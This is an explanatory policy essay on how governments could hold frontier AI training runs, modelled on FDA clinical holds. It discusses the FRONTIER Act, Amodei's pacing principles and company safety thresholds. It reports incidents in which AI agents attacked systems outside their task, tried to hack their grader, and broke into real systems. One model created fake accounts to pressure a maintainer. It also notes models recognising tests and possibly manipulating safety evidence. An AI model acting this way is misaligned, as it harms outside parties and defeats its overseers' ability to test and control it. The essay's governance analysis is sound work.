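In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists it among several voluntary measures. Amodei would like the law to require a much longer wait across the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

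According to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days in the AI Futures Project's model. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland suspects that the true figure is slightly higher. A 14-day wait after every new AI model would do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

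Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so the two results share its assumptions and don't confirm each other.

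These estimates are a fair test of the 14-day wait, which is meant to slow research, but a less fair test of the training delay. The six-week delay could be worthwhile even though it hardly slowed progress, if it prevented thieves from stealing the weights or if the next model turns out better aligned. Nobody outside the company can yet judge whether either is true.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog at 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. After reading the new essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50, and he thinks the driver has to stop.

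Häggström supposed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. Six 14-day waits would delay this by 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. He left out the training delay, which would add only another six weeks. He also objected that Amodei won't adopt the longer waits unless competitors do. Häggström argued that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever anyone else does.

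Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that AI can be built safely and would bring great benefits, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. By his estimate, the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months, so six weeks is a substantial part of such a lead.

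The disagreement is partly about what would happen if Anthropic stopped alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed, using invented odds, that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a less careful company does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, unless it persuaded others to stop or slow down. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop and raise awareness of the danger, so he presumably hopes that its example would change those odds.

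Lifland thinks a pause in research could signal to China that the United States is serious about an agreement to slow down. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to keep racing, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

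## What would have to be in place before a government could hold a training run?

The FDA can stop a drug trial with a telephone call for two reasons. The trial is unlawful without an exemption, and the sponsor has already sent in a file on the drug and the planned trial, so reviewers know what they are stopping and whom to call.

US officials who wanted to hold a training run would have neither advantage. Developers need no permission to train a model, and no federal law requires them to announce that a run has begun. Officials would have to discover the run, find a law that let them stop it, and then work out from scratch how dangerous it was.

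### Two ways to create the power

Congress could copy the FDA closely by making it unlawful to train certain models unless the developer had filed a description of the run and the regulator had raised no objection within, say, 30 days. Or Congress could leave training lawful and let a regulator order a stop when it found a danger.

A filing system would need enough skilled reviewers to read every file on time, including the files on harmless runs. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified this weakness in a proposal to require that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to run the tests. The FDA also works to a deadline, but its reviewers can impose a hold because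 a file contains too little information to judge. A training regulator would need the same power, because otherwise developers would benefit from filing late and disclosing little.

A new AI regulator should have a manageable number of files to review, since only a handful of companies train frontier models. But the FDA has decades of experience with drugs, while the AI regulator would have to hire many of its experts from the companies it was reviewing.

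A waiting period could also backfire. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the LessWrong contributor annawang (2026) considered making developers wait before training each new checkpoint but decided against it, partly because training methods keep improving during a delay, so the next run could produce a bigger jump in ability. This objection is weaker for a single wait before a run, because the developer could file while still preparing the data and chips. It would apply more strongly to a hold that lasted for months.

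A power to issue stop orders would need fewer reviewers, but the regulator would have to learn of the danger and then prove it. The most detailed version is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

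A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding, and would have to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. The FDA has a much easier task, because its holds don't expire and the sponsor has to supply the evidence.

Suppose a developer is about to pretrain a much larger model and has never tested whether its current one can break out of its practice environment. A regulator with the FDA's powers could hold the run until the developer did the tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would instead have to show that a model that doesn't yet exist poses a present or impending risk. The wording leaves some room for this, since a risk can be present before any disaster happens, but the order would be far easier to defend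 after a checkpoint had escaped.

The Secretary would also depend on developers and outside assessors to notice the danger. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of weights or loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Large developers would normally summarise the risks from their internal use of models every three months. The largest would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. But the government would not learn from any of these reports that a run was about to start.

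The bill does include a small requirement for permission. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. Operating without one carries a fine of $10,000 a day. A developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, which is about $900,000 a day, so the fine would add around 1% to its costs. Congress could turn this clause into something like an IND by requiring a description of each planned run, adding a waiting period and raising the penalty.

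Other measures are weaker on training. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would apply only at release, barring the deployment of models above a computing threshold unless the developer complied with a federal testing programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review before release, according to the Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), and its section 3(c) disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing of development. In an August letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), senators were still asking the administration what public standards it used to decide on restrictions, including those on development. The FRONTIER Act does cover training, and it would become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent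 catastrophic risk. It is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

Congress could both require developers to file before a training run and let the regulator order a run to stop. The FDA has both powers for clinical trials: a 30-day review before a trial starts and the authority to stop it at any time. The filing would give the regulator information early and make the developer responsible for producing evidence. The stop order would cover dangers that emerged during a run, and runs that nobody had filed. To find unfiled runs, the regulator would probably need records from cloud companies and chip suppliers, because a large run takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

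### What a developer would file

Developers already write some of the material a regulator would want. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that state and international rules on frontier AI generally require a safety framework, an assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities and measures to reduce the risk, and that nearly all require security for the weights. But a safety framework describes a company's general practices, so a regulator would also need a filing before training that describes the planned run in enough detail for a reviewer to object to part of it.

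| Pre-training filing | Closest counterpart in an IND |
|---|---|
| Purpose and size of the run, including planned computing power, dates and data centres | The general plan for the research, including roughly how many people will take the drug |
| Predicted capabilities, with a range and the reasoning behind it | Animal studies, from which reviewers estimate the effects on people |
| Test results and incidents from earlier models | Results from any earlier use of the drug in people |
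| Security of the weights | Manufacturing records and controls (a loose match) |
| Planned tests at checkpoints, and rules for stopping | The trial protocol, including monitoring and stopping rules |

The purpose of a run matters because the same amount of computing can produce quite different risks. A developer might use it to make a cheaper version of an existing model, or to train one specifically to do AI research. The regulator can use the run's size to judge how far the developer is going beyond what it has already tested.

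Predictions of what the model will be able to do would be the weakest part of the filing. Developers can use small runs to forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but forecasting whether that model will be able to hack into a bank is much harder. Animal studies have a similar weakness, and the FDA uses them anyway. A developer could give a range for each dangerous ability and name the test result that would show its forecast was wrong. The regulator could then compare forecasts with results over several models, and be more cautious with a company that repeatedly underestimated its models' dangerous abilities.

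The record of earlier models should include what went wrong outside formal tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software grading them. A developer planning a successor to such a model should have to report the incident, explain its cause and say what the developer has changed. The explanation may be mistaken, as Juno's was about fludarabine, but reviewers could at least ask how the developer had tested it.

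Weight security has no good equivalent in drug development. Manufacturing records show that a drug batch matches its label, and a stolen batch contains only a limited number of doses, whereas someone who steals a checkpoint can copy it indefinitely. Security should therefore be in place before the first valuable checkpoint exists. It is also one of the few items that inspectors could check directly before training began.

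In its test plan, the developer would list when it will save and test checkpoints, what it will test for, and which results will make it stop training. For example, it might commit to halting reinforcement learning if a checkpoint reached a computer outside its practice environment. annawang suggests that before testing each checkpoint, the developer send an auditor its hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights). The auditor could then confirm that the developer had tested the same checkpoint it later used.

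Plans will change during a run that lasts months. Drug sponsors file an amendment before they make a significant change to a protocol, and they can usually proceed without another 30-day wait. A training regulator could allow the same for most changes but require a new wait if the developer wanted to use far more computing power or add a new kind of training.

Spies and competitors would also want to steal a collection of such filings. The FDA keeps INDs confidential, and the FRONTIER Act would restrict its incident reports to staff who need to see them. A training regulator would need much better security than an ordinary agency, perhaps with a rule that reviewers read the most sensitive parts of each filing on the developer's premises.

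### Which runs to cover

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Legislators like this kind of threshold because a developer can estimate how much computing a run will use before it starts. But a developer with efficient training methods could build a highly capable model below the threshold, and the bill's emergency power would not apply to it.

The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the model would cross the threshold partway through the second stage. Congress would therefore have to base a pre-training filing on the computing a developer planned to use. Otherwise the filing would be due when most of the work was finished.

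The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. They would have to consider improvements in algorithms, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years, and its developer would not have to report it.

Covering developers by size avoids this problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A very large one has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft had instead used revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

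Spending is a better test than revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors but no products on sale could train a dangerous model, yet it would not count as large under the bill because a developer has to meet both tests. A test based only on company size would also cover too much, because big companies train many small models that pose no unusual danger.

A capability trigger would come closest to the actual concern. annawang proposes covering a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a waiting period, with a minimum capability level to exempt weak models. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring capability with a single index that combines many tests, ideally including some private ones that developers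 can't prepare for.

A capability trigger works well for deciding whether a run may continue past a checkpoint. But nobody can test a model before training it, so at the start of a run the trigger depends on the developer's forecast, and a developer that wants to avoid a filing has a reason to understate what the model will be able to do.

Congress could combine the three. Any company that spent more than a set amount on AI development would have to give brief notice of every run above a low computing threshold, perhaps 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would have to submit a full filing and wait only for runs that it expected to produce a model substantially more capable than its best existing one. If a checkpoint turned out to be more capable than forecast, the run would need a full filing from that point. Officials could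 raise or lower the computing threshold, and a mistake in setting it would matter less because the threshold would only determine who had to send a short notice.

### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. By the end of November he wanted it to be able to block training too. His second essay on pacing the frontier outlines a law based on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

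- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
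- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee, to examine its safety practices and risk controls.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, by blocking models that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

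*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that any decision to block a model follow a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process after what happened to Fable in June, but any other developer would have an interest in one too.

The risk assessment is the closest thing in the plan to an IND. But Amodei wants it when training begins and doesn't propose a waiting period, so reviewers would be reading it while the run went ahead. That may be tolerable in the first days of pretraining, when the model can do very little, but the developer would already be spending heavily and would resist stopping. A wait of a few weeks between the assessment and the start of the run would solve this.

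The 60-to-90-day wait comes after training and serves a different purpose. It would apply to every significantly more capable model, whether or not anyone had found a problem, and would end automatically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues would go further and bar companies from using a model for AI research until some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training.

Either rule would be hard to enforce because the regulator would have to know what employees were using a model for. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) says in *AI* that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version still lets staff use the new model for safety and security work. A law with the same exception would require regulators to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, and a lot of work does both. Lifland and colleagues faced this problem in another proposal, which would reserve perhaps a quarter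 of each company's computing power for safety. Auditors would check that the company published nearly all of the resulting code and outputs, so nobody would have to judge whether the work was really about safety.

Embedded evaluators could give a regulator much of the information that the FDA gets from INDs. In his September essay, Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and pointed to the supervisors who work inside some banks. He wanted the evaluators to examine training methods as well as finished models. They could tell a regulator whether a filing was accurate and whether the developer was following its own stopping rules. A law would need to require them to report to the regulator, because an evaluator who can only advise the company is like a trial's monitoring board.

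The fifth principle gives the government the most power. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh thinks that this principle and the power to block training together come close to a licence to train. They would allow a government to stop a run even when there is no imminent danger.

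The comparison with a licence seems slightly off. A licence applicant has to wait for approval, whereas under Amodei's plan, as with a clinical hold, training could begin unless the government objected. But Parekh is right that the absence of an imminence test matters, and it is the main difference from the FRONTIER Act. A regulator could act because a developer's safeguards had not kept up with its models, without having to predict a disaster.

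Amodei still rejects a general halt, so the government would block particular models while the rest of the industry carried on. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI capabilities, to be raised only as safeguards are proven. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. But Altman and Brockman proposed no enforcement and no role for government, according to Parekh.

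Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. The FRONTIER Act would instead stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It might override a state law requiring developers to file their training plans, even though the act itself requires no such filing.

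Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, so they would need enough Republican votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate on safety.

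## Which findings should trigger a hold on training?

The FDA's grounds for a clinical hold are more specific than the tests proposed in the FRONTIER Act or by Amodei. Five of them have a rough equivalent in AI training, but the rule about excluding patients because of their fertility does not.

### Translating the FDA's grounds

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the FDA can stop a trial that exposes participants to an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". In AI training, the public bears the risk. Officials could find that risk unreasonable if a checkpoint could break out of its practice environment, or if thieves had a realistic chance of stealing a checkpoint that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

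People in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and some may benefit, but nobody outside an AI company has agreed to bear the risk of its training run. That is a reason to set a stricter standard for AI training than for drug trials. However, training alone injures no one, and the harm comes later, if the model escapes or if someone steals it or uses it carelessly.

Regulators could count only the harm that could occur before their next chance to step in, so that they don't have to foresee every use of a general-purpose model. That would include theft of the model, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

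The FDA also asks whether the doctors running a trial are qualified. There is no recognised qualification for supervising a frontier training run, so a regulator would have to examine who watches the run, who can stop it and how fast. OpenAI tightened its arrangements after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff now receive an urgent alert if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A developer that let a model run programs overnight with nobody on call could fail the regulator's check.

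Setting a pass mark for the security of model weights is harder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that developers of the most dangerous models reach roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. But the company doesn't promise to do so unilaterally. A regulator that demanded this level immediately might have to hold every frontier training run, so it would probably have to start lower and raise the requirement on a published timetable.

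The FDA can also impose a hold when an investigator brochure is misleading or incomplete. The nearest equivalent in AI training is the information a developer gives the regulator and the company's internal evaluators. Leaving out an incident or reporting test results from a different checkpoint would be grounds for a hold. A wrong forecast should not be grounds by itself, because honest developers will sometimes be surprised.

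Officials wouldn't have to prove dishonesty to impose a hold, since an error is enough for the FDA to order one. This matters because AI systems may come to do much of the research behind safety assessments, and Anthropic warns in its policy that these systems might manipulate the evidence. If a developer did falsify results, the regulator could extend the hold to the developer's other training runs, as the FDA can with an investigator's other trials.

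This ground shouldn't apply to public documents, which companies may have good reason to redact. After reading the full version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August, METR thought the public version understated how much the company's AI progress had accelerated (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A regulator that had received the full version would have had no reason to order a hold on this ground.

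The most common reason for a training hold would probably be too little information to judge the risk. Missing information or safeguards also accounted for most of the FDA's holds at first review in 2013. A developer might not have tested its latest checkpoint for one of the listed dangers, or might be unable to explain an incident. OpenAI already accepts a version of this principle. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

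It is hard to know when the information is sufficient. The FDA can tell a sponsor roughly which animal studies a trial of a given length needs. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. According to its log of changes to the policy, it also wrote in February that it was becoming harder and more subjective to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. If a regulator held every run whose danger it could not rule out, it might never let a frontier run start. It would do better to publish a list of required tests, so that developers knew what to submit, and update the list between runs.

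The FDA can also stop a later-phase trial if its plan is clearly inadequate to answer the question the trial was meant to answer. For a training run, the equivalent is a test plan meant to establish whether the model is still safe enough to continue training. Such a plan would be clearly deficient if no possible result would make the developer stop, if the tests came only after the run had ended, or if the testers made too little effort to draw out what the model could do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for this, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low.

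Just as the FDA doesn't apply this ground in Phase 1, an AI regulator could apply it only to runs large or capable enough to need a full filing.

### Starting, interrupting and scaling up

Some findings would justify refusing to let a training run start but not interrupting one already under way. Missing information should be enough to block a start, because the developer can still fill gaps in its filing fairly easily at that point. For example, a regulator could refuse because the developer hadn't tested its current model for a listed danger, or hadn't let inspectors check the security of the weights.

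Interrupting a training run costs more than delaying its start, and officials may have only hours to decide. The grounds for a hold should therefore be events that are easy to recognise, such as the model escaping its practice environment, a test score far above the developer's forecast or a skipped safety test. If reviewers find a minor gap in the original filing, they could ask for the missing information while the run continues.

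If a regulator blocks the next scale-up, the developer keeps its current model and the revenue from it. The regulator also has more time, so it can consider evidence that takes longer to gather or is less certain. This includes an incident that the developer hasn't explained, safeguards that haven't improved since the last model, and a forecast that the next model will cross a capability threshold.

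In August 2026, OpenAI voluntarily kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. It wanted more evidence that its safeguards worked and that its models behaved as intended.

### What happens when a model crosses a company's line

Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds. The first covers AI that can help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers AI that can help well-funded teams develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, which for now means AI research.

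Crossing a threshold mainly adds safeguards. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats from employees or models. It also plans more ambitious security projects and systematic checks of its models' alignment.

Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving a model past the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. It can also choose to pause at other times.

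The chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals would pose anyway, the board and a trust that helps govern the company must also approve.

Anthropic's original, stricter policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

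On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the automated-research threshold. One way to meet it is with a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic relied on the other, which is to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

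Doubling the pace of AI progress is a hard requirement to meet because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective in a year. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, making training 81 times as effective.

Anthropic said it based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In an assessment published a day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

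The observed speed-up was already close to the threshold of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. It would be arbitrary to stop training at 2 and allow it at 1.97 when nobody can measure progress that precisely.

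There is a good case for letting a regulator act on an expected speed-up in AI progress. By the time test scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is finished. Anthropic has admitted that it once identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

But outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including predictions about future models. An expected speed-up could be a reason to block the next scale-up if the regulator saw the forecasts and later compared them with the results. It would be a weak reason to interrupt a run already under way.

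Meeting the threshold did not by itself commit Anthropic to stopping any training. The company said it was evaluating the implications, and 20 days later it disclosed the delay to its next pretraining run.

OpenAI's policy is stricter as written. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with High capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For Critical capabilities, the company must also do this during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has also pledged to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the pledge would let OpenAI resume development once it had specified the safeguards, even if it had not yet put them in place. An internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs.

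This policy had its first real test in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" is close to the FDA's "cannot confirm" standard for a hold.

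OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, many of the paused tasks had not resumed. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. Astra has since become available to the public. Crossing the highest threshold thus led to something like a partial hold, which OpenAI could lift task by task.

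OpenAI also decided when a model had reached the line. In July, before the Astra announcement, Fortune reported that some safety experts thought the models involved in the Hugging Face breach might already have crossed it. The company is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves itself comes later than Anthropic's doubling. It requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would meet the second condition only after making as much progress in three months as it would have made in 15 months at the 2024 pace.

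*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that both conditions would come too late. It proposes stopping development once a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. The two-month threshold is arbitrary, but a regulator could at least check whether a model had reached it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out "critical capability levels". The company says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches them (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, an internal body must approve a documented safety case before any broad deployment. A post quoted by AI for Less Suffering says the company has extended its approach to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s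 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

A regulator could demand more evidence when a model reaches any of these thresholds, since the companies already test for them. It would still need its own way to decide when the danger was serious enough to justify stopping training.

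### Weighing the danger against the delay

One simple rule is to impose a hold if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of serious harm if training continues, r is the share of that risk the hold would remove, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the cost of the delay. The left-hand side is the expected loss that the hold would avoid.

The numbers below are illustrative. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars, so suppose the damage, L, is $300 billion. Suppose a two-month hold costs $2 billion in idle chips, lost revenue and delayed benefits to the public.

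If p is 2% and r is 50%, the hold avoids an expected loss of $3 billion and is worth imposing. If p is 1% instead, the hold avoids $1.5 billion and isn't worth imposing. The table gives the expected loss avoided for a wider range of guesses.

| Chance of harm (p) | Hold removes 10% of the risk | Hold removes 50% | Hold removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.15 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.35 billion |
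| 2% | $0.6 billion | $3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 8% | $2.4 billion | $12 billion | $21.6 billion |

At a cost of $2 billion, five of the nine combinations favour a hold. The largest figure is 144 times the smallest, even though L and C stay the same.

Well-informed people could easily disagree about p by this much. No AI catastrophes have occurred from which to calculate a frequency, and tests of current models may be a poor guide to the next one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

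Officials don't need an exact value for p, however. They can calculate the value at which a hold breaks even, which is C ÷ (r × L), or about 1.3% if r is 50%. Then they can ask whether the developer's evidence shows that the risk is lower. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as a drug sponsor does.

The value of r depends partly on what the developer does during the hold. It may be high if the developer seals off its practice environments, but if the developer just waits two months and resumes unchanged, the hold has mostly postponed the harm. Juno's first ROCKET hold probably had a low r, because patients still died of brain swelling after the company removed fludarabine.

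It also depends on what competitors do. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause because a careful company that stops may leave frontier development to careless ones, which amounts to a claim that r can be negative. If r is negative, no loss would be large enough to justify the hold. A government could reduce this problem by imposing holds on all domestic developers with a similar model and fault, but it couldn't impose them on developers abroad.

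The rule is less useful when L is enormous. If the loss were $100 trillion, nearly a year of the world's economic output, the break-even chance of harm would be one in 25,000. No developer could show that its risk was that low, so the rule would favour holding every frontier run unless r was tiny or negative. People who expect AI to threaten human survival may accept that conclusion, in which case they disagree with Amodei mainly about r.

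Officials should also compare a full hold with cheaper measures. Suppose that p is 1%, and that stopping only the training in which models run code would cost $0.3 billion and remove 40% of the risk. This partial hold would avoid an expected loss of $1.2 billion, four times its cost, even though the full hold would fail the test.

Monitoring may require even fewer resources. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If monitoring like this already caught most dangerous behaviour, p would be lower and a hold would be harder to justify.

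### Would the Claude incidents have justified a hold?

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

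The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident from July in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It had tested Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

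Inadequate security would have been the clearest ground for a hold. Four break-ins during tests suggest that Anthropic's checks on its test environments were unreliable. A regulator could have stopped the company's cybersecurity tests, and any reinforcement learning in which Claude ran code, until Anthropic showed that the environments were properly sealed. OpenAI imposed a similar pause on itself after the Hugging Face breach. It stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

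A power limited to training would not have covered these incidents, because they happened during testing. Anthropic had already finished and released Mythos 5 in June. The regulator's authority would therefore have to cover tests of a model as well as its training runs.

The case for unreasonable risk is weaker for the existing models than for their successors. Amodei described Anthropic's incidents as less severe than OpenAI's, which he said had caused minimal economic damage. But when the UK institute replayed its scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, so a belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain the behaviour. A more capable model with the same tendency could do far more damage. A regulator would therefore have had good reason to block the next scale-up until Anthropic explained the tendency and showed that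 it had reduced it.

Anthropic would also have had to supply missing information, such as how many other tests had been connected to the internet and whether its training had rewarded this kind of recklessness. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

The test plan might have been deficient too, depending on what Anthropic wanted to learn. Testers who tell a model that everything is simulated can find out whether it is able to break into a system, but they learn little about whether it would refuse to attack a real one.

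Anthropic reported the four incidents itself, so there is no sign of misleading disclosure. If every such report led to a full hold, developers would have a reason to look less carefully for problems. Similar restraint is warranted in the UK case because the institute, not Anthropic, ran the test and chose the network settings. The test is evidence about Claude's behaviour, but those settings are not evidence about Anthropic's security.

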